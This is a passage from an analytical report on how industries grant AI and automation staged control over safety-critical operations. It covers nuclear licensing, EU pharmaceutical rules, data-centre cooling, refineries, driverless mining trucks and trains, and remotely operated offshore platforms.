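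In an opinion piece for Fierce Network, the communications analyst Stephen Saunders argues that regulating AI like any other software component is a category error. He says AI learns, changes and fails differently, so AI with a safety role needs its own rules. He sees the NRC's growing research on AI as an implicit admission of this.

The research is weaker evidence than he suggests, because an agency can keep its safety requirements and still need new methods to check whether an AI meets them. The Southwest Research Institute's findings suggest this. His argument is much stronger for a model that keeps learning during operation, because such a model is as hard to fit into 10 CFR 50.59 as into a chemical plant's management of change. The NRC could require the model to stay fixed between reviews, which existing rules can probably accommodate. To allow continuous learning, it would need a rule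 on how far the model may change before it needs another evaluation.

Saunders is also worried about political pressure. He reports that the Trump administration has proposed cutting the NRC's 2027 budget by about 8% and removing nearly 200 posts, and has called the agency's approach "outdated and overly risk-averse". The NRC spends less than $1 billion a year and recovers over 80% of it from the companies it regulates. By those figures, taxpayers would save roughly $16 million at most, so he concludes that the real aim is a weaker regulator. A 2025 executive order had already required a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's rules, Power Magazine reports.

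Advocates of faster licensing point out that only two reactors approved under the 1989 licensing process have reached commercial operation, according to the American Action Forum. Licensing was not the only obstacle, though. By the Forum's count, the NRC approved eight of 20 applications, and companies suspended or abandoned the other approved projects because of cost or other factors. Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53*, also in favour of faster licensing, says that operator requirements designed for large plants can become a main source of cost for smaller, more autonomous ones.

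Part 53 is poor evidence that the regulator has given in to pressure. The NRC began work on it in 2019, after Congress ordered it to, and published the proposed rule in October 2024, before the executive orders. The staff cuts are a more serious concern for AI. There are arguments for both flexible rules and fewer reviewers, but they are a bad combination. A fixed minimum crew is easy to enforce, but it takes experienced reviewers to judge a company's own case for a smaller crew or an autonomous controller.

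### Fixed and learning models in medicine factories

European medicine regulators instead propose to exclude some kinds of AI by name. Medicine manufacturers must follow good manufacturing practice, a set of rules on quality and record-keeping. PIC/S, an international group of medicine inspectorates, and the European Commission have jointly consulted on a draft, *Annex 22*, that would add guidance on AI to these rules. The draft covers critical uses, those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

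| Kind of model | Behaviour | Position in critical uses |
|---|---|---|
| Static and deterministic | Does not learn during use, and the same input always gives the same output | Allowed, with testing and change control |
| Dynamic | Keeps learning during use | Excluded |
| Probabilistic | The same input may give different outputs | Excluded |
| Generative AI, including language models | Produces new content, such as text | Excluded; in other uses, qualified people must ensure the output is suitable |

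Suppose an AI sets the cooling rate of a tank in which a drug's active ingredient crystallises. This use is critical because the cooling rate affects the size of the crystals, and so how quickly a tablet dissolves. A controller could qualify if its parameters are fixed and it always picks the action it rates highest, but not if it sometimes tries a random action to learn from the result. Engineers could retrain the model between production runs, but they would have to document the change and either test the new version or justify not testing it.

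Before testing, an expert on the process must describe the inputs the model will receive, including rare variations, and approve the criteria for success. The model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the company needs to measure its operators' current performance. The AI at ENEOS Materials might not have met this requirement, since the version chosen for the closed-loop test still let some readings vary more than the operators had.

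The test data must be independent of the training data and large enough to give adequate statistical confidence for every relevant subgroup. For example, to show that an AI inspecting vials for glass particles misses fewer than one defective vial in 1,000, a company needs to test it on about 3,000 defective vials without a miss. If two production lines have different lighting, the company may need that many from each.

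These tests suit an AI that inspects vials better than one that controls a tank, because stored data cannot show what would happen after a controller makes an error. A simulator could, but under the draft, companies should avoid generated test data and fully justify any they use. A manufacturer that wants to use AI for closed-loop control would have to justify using simulated data or collect evidence through carefully limited production trials.

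### The status of Annex 22

The exclusions may change. Responses to the consultation, which ended in October 2025, suggested support for allowing technologies such as generative AI. The European Medicines Agency's *Good manufacturing practice* describes a workshop that the agency arranged for 30 June and 1 July 2026 to hear from experts. The agency asked them how the annex could accommodate adaptive and probabilistic models, whether guardrails can reliably contain false outputs, and how those guardrails would stay effective as a model changes. It also asked whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough.

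Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* reports that the draft drew about 1,300 comments. In February 2026 the EMA expected a final document by the end of the year, but on 4 November the text was still a draft. Meanwhile, companies can use AI under the general rules. Arnold & Porter's *Advancing AI Adoption In Manufacturing Under The Existing FDA & EMA Frameworks* (2026) argues that those rules are flexible enough in both the United States and Europe, as long as a company justifies and governs an AI like any other control. The NRC takes a similar view of its own regulations.

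The draft annex puts less weight on human approval than the nuclear rules put on human operators. It treats human review partly as a substitute for testing. If a company tests a model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision, it must monitor that person's performance as it would in any manual process, and may need someone to review every output. This implies that a fixed model that has passed the full tests could act without human sign-off.

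Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant who wrote the Pharmaceutical Online article, gives an example of how little such review can achieve. A client used an AI to rate the seriousness of production incidents, and the quality team approved each rating. Months later, a site-by-site review showed that one packaging site had never received a high rating. The model had learned from a sterile manufacturing site, and it rated incidents low or medium when it didn't find words such as "sterile". Every rating had looked plausible by itself. The client now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the AI at a site that was not in its training data.

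## Staged autonomy in data centres, gas processing and petrochemicals

Owners of data centres, gas plants and refineries seldom need a regulator's permission to give AI more control, so they have mostly worked out their own stages. Google, an early adopter, moved the cooling of some of its data centres from AI advice to direct AI control in about two years.

### Google's data-centre cooling

Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which chillers, pumps and cooling towers carry outdoors. Many combinations of temperatures and flows keep the servers cool enough, and some use much less electricity than others. In 2016 Google and its AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended better combinations to the operators. eWeek's *Google Uses AI to Save Energy in Its Data Centers* (2016) reported that the system had cut cooling energy by 40% in tests.

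The operators learned from the recommendations, for example to spread the cooling load over more machines. But carrying them out took too much effort and supervision, according to *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018), and the operators asked whether they could have the savings without the manual work. The request to drop human sign-off therefore came from the people giving it, which must have made the change easier to accept.

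By August 2018 the AI was controlling the cooling directly in what Google called "multiple" data centres, with operators supervising. Every five minutes, a program in the cloud reads thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. The program rejects low-confidence actions and any that would break the operators' limits, then picks the actions predicted to use the least energy. It sends these to the data centre, where the local control system checks them against its own limits before carrying them out.

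The local check still works if the cloud software has a bug or a message arrives corrupted. It helps less against a hazard nobody thought of, because neither list of limits will cover it.

Google counts this double check and the confidence test among eight safety mechanisms. The cloud program and the site communicate constantly, and software continuously checks for broken limits. If the AI breaks a limit, the system switches smoothly to a neutral state so that the equipment doesn't jolt. Conventional rules on site serve as the fallback. Operators can leave AI control at any time, and their commands override the AI's.

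At launch, the AI-controlled cooling was 12% more efficient than the historical baseline. Nine months later, the improvement was around 30%. These figures measure electricity used per unit of cooling, so the data centre's total electricity use fell by much less. If cooling took a tenth of the electricity, a 30% saving would cut the total by 3%.

Gamble and Gao attribute the rise to more data, and the number of training examples did grow from about 12 million to more than 80 million. The weather may also have contributed. Their chart runs from September 2017 to July 2018, and one Google operator was impressed by how the AI used winter conditions to make colder water. A comparison with past performance cannot separate the effects of data and weather.

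Direct control saved 30%, less than the 40% reported for the earlier system. Google had kept the new controller within a narrow operating range and planned to widen it later. The two figures are also not directly comparable, because the 30% is an average and Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) gives the older figure as "up to" 40%.

### Alternate days in two buildings

A later trial in commercial buildings allowed a fairer comparison. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane tested a similar AI at a university and at a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The AI and Trane's rule-based controller ran each cooling plant on alternate days for three months. The researchers discarded data from the two hours after each handover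 and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads.

The AI cut energy use by about 9% at one site and 13% at the other. These savings are smaller than Google's, but the evidence for them is much better. Trane had tuned its rules before the trial, so the AI was compared with a better controller than most buildings have. It saved most in cool weather and at low load, because there is little to optimise when equipment runs near full capacity. This adds to the suspicion that winter weather increased Google's reported savings.

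The system controlled 12 settings, including water temperatures, flows and the number of pumps. Every five minutes it generated up to 100,000 combinations that satisfied 59 fixed limits on its actions. Ten neural networks then predicted each combination's energy use and 24 plant readings, which also had limits. The system discarded any combination that might take a reading past its limit, and added a safety margin where the networks' predictions differed. It normally chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, but 5% of the time it tried a promising one with a less certain outcome. Fixed rules determined how many chillers to run, because the plant had to avoid switching them on and off more than once every two hours.

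The AI could take control only after an operator flipped a switch. Either Trane or the researchers could remove it, and Trane then had to flip the switch again to let it back in. The plant also returned automatically to its ordinary rules if the AI exceeded a limit by too much or found no permissible action. Several times the AI found no permissible action because some of the building managers' limits conflicted. The managers had never had to write them down so precisely before.

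The researchers had no accurate simulator, so the AI learned from the real plant and they retrained it every day. It learned little from the historical data because Trane's rules had kept many settings constant. As a result, the early models predicted the plant's behaviour from its current state and ignored the AI's actions. The usual accuracy scores did not reveal this problem, but the team found it by testing the models on a few dozen relationships that engineers already knew, such as the power wasted by running too many chillers at low load. The combined result on these tests then became the main test for installing a new version. A chemical plant could use similar tests when it reviews a retrained model.

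The AI also learned to work around a miscalibrated sensor. The supply water had to stay at or below 45°F (about 7°C), but a chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the one on the supply pipe. The AI set the chiller to 47°F and got water at 45°F, which saved energy without breaking the limit. But if a technician had corrected the chiller's sensor, the same setting would have produced water 2°F too warm until the AI adapted. An owner who approves a learned controller should therefore decide what happens to it after routine maintenance.

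### How data centres use AI cooling now

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the building trials as two field experiments, not a lasting rollout. For data centres, *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that evidence from working installations lags behind the algorithms. Uptime Institute, which inspects and rates data centres, reports that operators increasingly use AI to optimise cooling, but that the double-digit savings they quote may be a poor guide to savings at other sites.

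Most data centre operators still don't trust AI to control their equipment. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) draws on responses from more than 800 owners and operators in spring 2026. Denise Dubie reports in Network World that 31% trusted AI to control equipment settings and 16% were comfortable with automated configuration changes. An earlier Uptime survey covered by IEEE Spectrum found one in three and 14%, so opinion has hardly moved. Operators have more confidence in AI that analyses sensor data or predicts maintenance needs.

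These surveys measure trust, which may not match use. Uptime Institute notes that cloud companies and firms that rent out data-centre space run some of the most advanced pilots, and can repeat a success across many sites. A few such companies could therefore have AI cooling a large share of the world's servers even if most survey respondents had never tried it.

### Several AI agents at the Fadhili gas plant

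Saudi Aramco has put AI in charge of a more dangerous process at its Fadhili gas plant. Raw natural gas can contain carbon dioxide and hydrogen sulphide, which is poisonous. In the acid gas removal unit, a solution of chemicals called amines absorbs both. Steam heats the solution to drive them off so that the plant can reuse it. Using more amine and steam cleans the gas more thoroughly but costs more.

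Yokogawa (2025) announced in October 2025 that several AI agents, separate controllers that work together, were directly controlling the core of this unit. They use FKDPP, the reinforcement learning method used on the ENEOS Materials column. Yokogawa trained the agents in a simulator, evaluated their reliability and connected them to the plant's distributed control system (DCS) to use its safety functions. The companies introduced the AI in three phases, optimising one section after another until the agents controlled the core process. According to Engineer Live's *AI agency*, the plant's interlocks stayed intact.

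Adding agents gradually makes it easier to trace problems between them. If one agent reduces the amine flow while another reduces the steam, too much hydrogen sulphide could stay in the gas. If that begins the week after engineers add a new agent, they can start by checking how it interacts with the others.

Yokogawa reports a 10% to 15% cut in amine and steam use, about 5% less power use, a steadier process and far fewer manual interventions. It calls these results initial and says a detailed evaluation is under way. The announcement includes no baseline, test period or figure for the hydrogen sulphide left in the treated gas, so outsiders can't check whether the savings made the gas less pure. "Amine usage" could mean either the flow around the unit or the amount of chemical lost and replaced. An Aramco executive praises the project in the same announcement but gives no figures.

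The announcement also doesn't specify which valves or setpoints the agents may change, or who can stop them. Operators can presumably switch them off, as at Yokkaichi. How well the agents would cope with unfamiliar situations is uncertain. Engineer Live says they are robust enough for critical energy plants because they can adapt to scenarios outside their training, but Yokogawa, in its own definition, claims this only "to a certain extent".

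### Crude oil distillation at Kawasaki

The best refinery example comes from a plant owner. ENEOS Corporation (2024) reports that its AI began running the crude oil distillation unit at the Kawasaki refinery continuously in January 2024. The AI now also keeps the unit stable through changes of crude, which the company had not yet tried ten months earlier.

On the crude unit, the AI monitors 930 sensors and adjusts 13 valves at once to control 24 key readings, such as product properties. On the refinery's butadiene unit, where the company started, it monitors 363 sensors and adjusts nine valves (ENEOS, 2023).

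Handling changes of crude was a sensible next step after steady running. Each crude has a different mix of light and heavy components, so the right temperatures and flows shift when the refinery switches to a new one. The disturbance is large, but operators know when it will happen, and engineers can test the AI against the refinery's records of many earlier changes.

ENEOS says the AI is more stable and efficient than manual operation, but it does not publish percentages or explain who can stop the AI. It does not name the type of model either, though a neural network is likely because its partner, Preferred Networks, specialises in deep learning. ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes both units as being in regular operation. In 2024 the company planned to extend the system to its other refineries, but Kawasaki is still the only example of automated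 operation in a February interview (ENEOS, 2026). ENEOS also wants AI at nine refineries by fiscal 2026, but that AI is for maintenance.

Suppliers describe similar control at other refineries. *AI optimisation in closed-loop control* (Tan, 2026) explains the method used by Imubit, Tan's employer. A model learns how a unit behaves by training on years of plant history, and a reinforcement learning controller practises on that model before it sends setpoints to the real unit every few minutes. Imubit says plant engineers set the limits and operators can switch the controller off. Tan also calls the models "continuously learning", and a refinery should find out exactly what that means before its safety review.

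### Borouge and Honeywell at Ruwais

The petrochemicals company Borouge has a more ambitious aim at its Ruwais complex in Abu Dhabi, which is to have AI help deal with abnormal situations. In June 2025 it agreed to test the idea with the control-system supplier Honeywell (*Honeywell and Borouge Launch AI-Powered Autonomous Petrochemical Operations in UAE*, 2025). The stated goal was the industry's first AI-driven control room for full-scale, real-time operation. The companies ran trials in live production that year and announced a successful proof of concept in January 2026. In June 2026 Honeywell launched the product, Experion Cognition, and planned to start selling it in the third quarter.

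The benefits in the January announcement, *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026), are projections. The results "indicate the potential" for up to 20% more efficiency, 20% less downtime and up to 15% lower operating costs. Trials lasting less than a year could hardly have measured the downtime figure. If a plant normally has five unplanned stops a year, a 20% reduction would leave four, and the number often varies by more than that by chance.

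*Honeywell Introduces Experion Cognition to Deliver Autonomous Control Room Operations* (2026), the June launch announcement, reports that the software predicted alarms an average of five to ten minutes ahead in "multiple pilots". It gives no other measured result, no separate figure for Ruwais and no count of false warnings.

Neither announcement lists anything the AI did at Ruwais without approval, and descriptions of the product suggest that it may have done little. Control Global's *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release* (2026) reports that the software can act in closed loop, for example by replacing the reading from a drifting sensor with a calculated value. But in Control Global's *Experion puts an expert AI assistant at each user's elbow*, Honeywell's Graeme Laycock says that it makes changes "OK'd by the user", who can pause it and review its proposed actions. Control Global's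 *Honeywell offers virtual angels for your shoulder* reports that the assistant asks for confirmation when a user tells it to cut a feed rate at a certain temperature.

These accounts are compatible if each plant can choose which actions need approval. They suggest that Ruwais tested an adviser that could perhaps take a few actions by itself. Borouge's next step is to demonstrate the technology further and consider where else to use it, so the AI-driven control room is still a plan. Honeywell's other named pilots are similar, with Chevron using the software for guidance on alarms and TotalEnergies using it to predict steam disturbances that could trip a unit.

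### Why cooling moved early

The table sets the five cases side by side.

| Case | What the AI may change | Who can stop it | Result | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centres | Cooling settings, within operators' limits | Operators, or automatic exit | 12%, later about 30%, better than past efficiency | Google |
| Two commercial buildings | 12 cooling settings, with fixed rules for the number of chillers | Trane, the researchers, or automatic exit | 9% and 13% less energy, measured on alternate days | Luo and colleagues, who built the AI |
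| Fadhili gas plant | Core of the acid gas unit, details unpublished | Not stated | 10–15% less amine and steam, about 5% less power (initial) | Yokogawa, the supplier |
| Kawasaki crude unit | 13 valves | Not stated | Better than manual operation, no figures | ENEOS, the owner |
| Ruwais petrochemicals | Possibly sensor values, other changes with approval | Operators | Up to 20% more efficiency (projected) | Borouge and Honeywell |

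Cooling was a good place to start. The goal is to use less electricity, and a meter shows the result within minutes. Luo and colleagues note that the load in a Google data centre is fairly steady, and conventional rules can take over at any time. A bad setpoint may waste power or, at worst, shut down some servers, which is expensive but far less dangerous than a release of hydrogen sulphide. Google also owned the buildings, the data and the AI, so it did not need to agree with a supplier on who would pay for a mistake.

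Evidence also builds up quickly. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. In three months of alternating days, the AI and the old controller therefore each made about 13,000 decisions per building under similar conditions. The owners of Fadhili and Kawasaki could in principle run the same kind of comparison in steady operation, which would be more convincing than the results they and their suppliers have published.

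### Why abnormal situations need more authority

Nobody can run that comparison on emergencies, because they are rare and differ from one another. Success is also harder to recognise. If an AI predicts an alarm and changes something, and the alarm never sounds, the AI may have prevented a shutdown or its prediction may have been wrong.

The fallback is also weaker when something has gone wrong in the plant. If an optimiser stops working in steady operation, the plant can usually keep running on the last good setpoints. After a pump fails, that may be the most dangerous choice, and the conventional control that would take over may already have failed to cope. An AI that handles such situations also needs permission for bigger actions, such as cutting the feed or deciding which sensor to trust.

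When an AI replaces a sensor reading, it changes the information that operators and other control systems rely on. Suppose the pressure sensor on the distillation column reads 1.15 bar and the AI calculates that the true value is 1.0. If the sensor has drifted, substituting 1.0 keeps the column steady. But if the pressure really is rising, the control loop receives a false 1.0 and stops opening the cooling valve, while the operator's screen looks normal. The safety instrumented system (SIS) can still shut off the steam, provided it has its own sensor that the AI cannot overwrite.

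Honeywell argues that AI should have this authority because operators are overloaded during upsets. Colin Hams, who manages the product, says that operators can supervise hundreds of variables in steady operation but can follow only three to five in an upset. Manual interventions can then rise from a few an hour to hundreds, and an AI that asks for approval each time adds to the load. In the simulated formaldehyde plant, an AI adviser made no significant difference when a cooling fault set off a flood of alarms.

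To limit the risk, Honeywell has process experts verify every response before operators can use it. A small language model helps turn written procedures into instructions beforehand but does not generate new ones during an upset, which makes the responses much easier to review. The diagnosis can still be wrong, because one of the software's agents uses machine learning to find anomalies. Even a well-tested procedure for a drifting sensor does harm if the sensor is reading correctly.

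A plant could decide which AI actions need approval by how easily an operator can undo them. It might let the AI replace a sensor value without approval, as long as the screen flags the change and still shows the original reading. Cutting the feed loses production and disturbs the units downstream, so it should require approval for longer. A warning five to ten minutes ahead gives an operator time to consider the cut, if the warnings are usually right.

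## Staged autonomy in mines, railways and offshore platforms

Operators at Ruwais will still be in their control room, whatever the AI there ends up doing. Mining companies in Western Australia, by contrast, have taken the drivers off trains and trucks. In the North Sea, the oil company Aker BP has moved one platform's control room ashore and is building other platforms that will usually have nobody on board.

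Most of this automation runs on rules written by engineers, not on trained models. Rio Tinto's trains follow signals and calculated speed limits, and the established haul-truck systems follow programmed routes and brake for obstacles. Some newer truck systems probably use trained models to recognise objects. These cases are therefore good evidence of how regulators come to accept machines with nobody aboard, but weak evidence of how regulators would judge a trained model.

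### Rio Tinto's driverless trains

Rio Tinto carries iron ore from its mines in the Pilbara, a remote region of Western Australia, to the coast on its own railway. In February 2012 it announced that it would automate the trains for US$518 million and finish in 2015. It finished in December 2018, and Mining Magazine's *Rio Tinto's driverless train delivers first iron ore batch* gives the cost as US$940 million, over 80% more than announced.

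Trial runs of Rio Tinto's driverless trains began in 2014, according to *Freight train of Rio Tinto delivers first load of iron*. The next year, the company tested the onboard systems, the signalling and the link to its operations centre in Perth. By the end of March 2018, the trains were driving themselves for about 65% of all train kilometres, according to Business News' *Rio driverless trains in first delivery*. Drivers stayed aboard during this period to take over if necessary, much as operators do under supervised autonomy.

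The national rail safety regulator approved driverless operation of Rio Tinto's ore trains on 16 May 2018, according to Railway Gazette's *Driverless heavy haul train completes first iron ore delivery*. Rio Tinto (2018) told investors it would introduce the trains in phases. On 10 July, the first loaded train to run without a driver carried about 28,000 tonnes of ore more than 280 kilometres to port. Rio Tinto reported that operators monitored it from Perth, over 1,500 kilometres away. The trains had run more than three million kilometres autonomously by the time the state government celebrated the project's completion in 2019 (Government of Western Australia's *McGowan Government congratulates Rio Tinto on AutoHaul*).

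Public accounts of the launch barely explain the three-year delay or the extra cost. The dates suggest that the technology caused more of the delay than the regulator did, because in July 2017, well after the planned finish, autonomous running still covered only about a fifth of the railway's operations. But it isn't clear when Rio Tinto applied for accreditation, so the regulator may have caused some of the delay.

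People in Perth still set the route for each Rio Tinto train. Computers on board and in the operations centre then drive the train, including through 42 public level crossings, according to Rail Skills Hub's *Rio Tinto’s driverless train system was a world first in rail technology*.

Safe to Work's *What are the safety values of autonomous mining vehicles* lists three derailments between 2019 and June 2023. In the last, about 30 wagons overturned and damaged nearly 700 metres of track. Nobody was hurt, but a driver in the locomotive might also have escaped injury. Judging whether automation made the railway safer would also require the distance the driverless trains had covered and the derailment rate for trains with drivers.

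### From a few trucks to thousands

The mining equipment maker Komatsu put the first commercial driverless haul trucks on the market in 2008 and commissioned its 1,000th very large driverless truck in April 2026 (Power Progress, *Komatsu reaches autonomous mining milestone*, 2026). The mining company BHP began using driverless trucks at its Jimblebar iron ore mine in 2014 and converted the mine's whole fleet over the next three years (*BHP’s Henry signals new technology a focus in first speech*).

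*Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024) puts the world total at 1,070 autonomous trucks in 2022, 706 of them in Australia, and cites a forecast of over 1,800 by the end of 2025. The research firm GlobalData was already tracking 3,832 in July 2025, more than half of them in China, according to HVIA's *WA leads way on autonomous vehicles*. The two counts may not cover the same kinds of truck, but the number clearly grew fast.

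Individual mines still introduce autonomous trucks in stages. At its South Flank mine, BHP planned to convert 41 trucks and adapt about 180 other machines over 15 months, one zone at a time (Decena, 2022). The supplier EACON started with six trucks at a Western Australian gold mine in July 2026. These ran without safety drivers, but only on the day shift while the site team prepared for night operations (EACON Mining Technology, *Autonomous Retrofitted HD1500 Fleet Begins Day-Shift Autonomous Operations in Western Australia*, 2026).

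### Who may enter the autonomous zone

Mines confine driverless trucks to a marked zone and control who enters it, because a truck carrying 300 tonnes can't swerve around someone who steps into its path. *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), the code of practice from the state's Department of Mines and Petroleum, recommends controlled entry points, signs and perimeter protection, and suggests separate roads for light vehicles. People who work in the zone need training in its rules, and even an emergency crew may need an escort from the autonomous mining team.

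Inside the zone, the control system assigns each truck a stretch of road ahead of it, which miners call its permission line. Vehicles with drivers carry a screen that shows these lines, and they report their positions so that the system can keep a virtual safety bubble around them. If a vehicle crosses a truck's permission line, the truck brakes.

This works only if people use it properly. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite cases in which drivers of light vehicles forgot to lock areas in the system that should have been closed, and trucks drove into them.

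Western Australia wrote its safety code because its mining law did not specifically cover autonomous systems, according to PACE Today's *WA launches world first autonomous safety codes*. Mines can follow the code or use another method that is at least as safe, and courts can treat the code as evidence of what a mine should have known. A new mine had to submit a project management plan to the regulator. For an existing mine, the code treats driverless trucks as a substantial change that calls for an addendum to the plan. The plan covers the system's limits, its layers of protection, how it reaches a safe state when it fails, and how the mine will test it and train people. The mine should be at least as safe as one with drivers, even if communications fail.

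A mine must report a truck that fails to stop on command but not one that fails to start, which is nearly always the safer failure.

The code excludes railways and remote operations centres. Excluding the centres has become a weakness because mines increasingly move their controllers there. One controller told researchers that each controller looked after about 25 trucks on average, and some went six hours without a break. The state's chief inspector of mines, Martin Ralph, told Australia's Mining Monthly that the code was under review to reflect new safety law and changes in technology.

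### What investigators found

In August 2014 a driverless truck at Jimblebar turned into the path of a water cart, whose driver suffered minor injuries. The truck detected the cart but, at about 40 km/h, could not stop in time. It was following its assigned route through an intersection that was in the control system but that nobody had marked on the ground. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* lists poor management of changes to the road layout among the causes.

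Canadian Mining Journal's *Western Australia launches code for autonomous mining systems* links the code to this collision. But the code took 18 months to write and came out in 2015, so work on it must have started before the collision. The finished code does list failure to mark a virtual intersection on the ground as a risk to consider.

Two collisions in early 2019 involved only driverless trucks. In one, at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine, a truck stopped when it lost its wifi connection and later reversed into a parked truck. *Not so autonomous* reports that Fortescue's chief executive said the autonomous system had not failed. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues reply that a communications error of some kind evidently occurred. The wifi network should count as part of such a system when someone decides whether to approve it.

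A month later, heavy rain at Jimblebar sent one truck sliding into another. BHP had not applied its speed restrictions because the rain came so suddenly, and the regulator ordered it to put adequate controls in place, according to Fully Loaded. The code's only advice on rain was a general line about suspending work in bad weather, as Mining Technology's *Two autonomous trucks collide in heavy rain at BHP’s Jimblebar hub* points out. Without a driver to see the wet road, the controller has to rely on people in the pit to report it.

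The most instructive case for a chemical plant is a near miss in December 2019, in which two autonomous trucks stopped after a communications trailer failed. According to WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286*, the trucks still had a connection but had stopped because nearby vehicles had lost theirs. Staff thought the trucks could not restart, so they sent two operators to drive them away and began switching off the other vehicles' systems. When the last system went off, that vehicle's safety bubble disappeared. The trucks sounded their horns and resumed their last command just as the operators were about to climb aboard. One operator got into the cab and took control, and the other jumped clear.

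Every component had worked as designed, but the trucks were waiting in a mode that looked like a shutdown. In *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021), WorkSafe Western Australia asked mines to define the states in which people may approach a truck and to make those states recognisable in the field.

### Injury and incident figures

BHP reports the largest safety gains. Its *Melbourne Mining Club* (2022) credits truck automation at Jimblebar and Newman with a 90% fall in vehicle near misses that could have killed someone, but doesn't give the number of near misses or the hours driven. BHP has also reported 75% fewer collisions at Jimblebar than at its mines without driverless trucks, according to AMSJ's *Mining giant accelerates automation after fewer accidents*, but those mines may differ in size, traffic and road layout.

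The best figures expressed as rates show a much smaller difference. *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022) analysed 998 incidents at a Western Australian mine, which Burgess-Limerick and colleagues identify as Jimblebar. Over the financial years 2014 to 2018, trucks with drivers averaged 968 incidents per million hours and driverless trucks averaged 866, about 11% fewer.

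Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite the same study as showing that the mine's overall incident rate fell by more than 90% over four years. Both results can be true if the rates fell steeply during the period, for example as staff gained experience with the new trucks. In that case, replacing drivers can't by itself explain the improvement.

An incident rate also misses the main benefit of driverless trucks, which is that nobody is inside to be hurt when one slides into an earth bank. At about one incident per thousand hours, most incidents must be minor. Pascoe and colleagues found that the typical hazard changed from driver awareness to road conditions, and concluded that automation transforms a mine's risks but does not eliminate them.

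The remaining danger is mostly to people in other vehicles. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues reviewed 53 summaries of incidents with driverless trucks that the state regulator published between 2010 and 2021. In 18 of them, a vehicle with a driver strayed into a truck's path, and seven of those incidents ended in a collision. The summaries describe what went wrong but don't give hours driven, so they can't be used to calculate an incident rate.

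In July 2026, a haul truck and a light vehicle collided at a Queensland coal mine, killing the light vehicle's passenger and injuring its driver, while the truck's driver was unhurt (Resources Safety & Health Queensland's *Fatal accident involving light vehicle at coal mine* (2026)). Taking the driver out of the truck would not have protected the passenger, and the accident shows why keeping haul trucks and light vehicles apart matters even when the trucks have drivers.

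### Aker BP moves the control room ashore

Aker BP's Ivar Aasen platform stands about 175 kilometres off Norway. The development plan, which the authorities approved in 2013, already required that operators could run the field from land, according to *Aker BP Ivar Aasen use of onshore control room* by Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator. Aker BP built two identical control rooms, one on the platform and one in Trondheim, and used the offshore room first. In November 2018, Havtil consented to moving control to Trondheim, and the room there took over in January 2019.

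Havtil had to accept that the people controlling the platform would no longer share the danger with the roughly 70 people on board or be able to walk out and look at the equipment, and that they would depend on a communications link. If the link fails, the duplicate control room could serve as a fallback, as long as someone on the platform can still run it.

After the move, people made the same decisions from further away, and software gained no new authority. The control room still monitors production, activates work permits and handles vessels and helicopters that come within 500 metres, according to Aker BP's *Ivar Aasen now operated from Trondheim*. The rest of the offshore crew stayed offshore, according to Offshore Energy's *Aker BP transfers Ivar Aasen operations to onshore control room*.

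Operators in Stavanger will run the three platforms of Yggdrasil, Aker BP's next big development. Two will normally have nobody on board, and the company hopes to leave the third, Hugin A, empty for periods. Gerhard Koch of Siemens Energy, which supplies the control systems, says in POWER that the plan is for AI to flag anomalies, rank tasks and draft shift plans, while people keep the final authority. This is advisory mode, in the terms used for the distillation column. Starting the whole field with one button remains an ambition.

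Koch's account suggests that a one-button start is difficult because pumps, compressors and subsea equipment have to stop and start in a precise order while well pressures change from day to day. One wrong step can lose a week's production or mean flying technicians out by helicopter. Havtil would have to accept that software can manage this sequence with nobody nearby to inspect a stuck valve, which is far more than it accepted at Ivar Aasen.

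Yggdrasil has not yet produced any oil, so it has no operating record. It received power from shore in June 2026, and the last platform deck left the yard in July (PortNews' *Aker BP sends Hugin B topside to Yggdrasil*). In October Aker BP raised its cost estimate by 9.8% (Offshore Engineer's *Costs Rise for Aker BP's Yggdrasil and Valhall-Fenris Oil and Gas Projects* (2026)). On 13 November it confirmed that it still expects first production in summer 2027 (NewsX's *AKER BP* (2026)).

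### Whether the same grounds apply to a chemical plant

One advantage mines and railways had when they asked for approval was that they could largely control who came near the machines, although the 42 level crossings show that a regulator doesn't insist on a complete barrier. Keeping people out of a chemical plant protects them from a small leak, but does little to protect a town downwind from a large release of toxic gas.

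Having a single operator also helped. Rio Tinto runs the mines, the railway and the ports, so there was no argument about who had to fix a problem. This is the easiest advantage for chemical plants to reproduce, because most of them also have one operator. The advantage is weaker where a neighbouring company supplies steam or cooling water, or where a vendor can update the AI.

Automation in a mine also takes people out of danger. In the United States, moving equipment that regulators class as powered haulage caused 13 of 33 mining deaths in 2025, according to KGUN 9's *U.S. Department of Labor reports fatality at Morenci mine*. A regulator can accept some new risks from automation if it removes the driver from a vehicle or the crew from a platform. But the operator of a distillation column usually sits in a control room well away from it, so replacing that person with an AI protects hardly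 anyone. The technicians who work beside the column remain as exposed as before. An owner who wants unattended operation therefore has to show that the AI adds very little risk, because there is almost no safety gain to offset it.

The biggest difference is in what happens when the machine stops. The examples below are simplified.

| | How it stops | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Haul truck | Brakes, within seconds | It slides, or restarts with someone nearby |
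| Ore train | Brakes, over a long distance | It blocks a crossing or the line |
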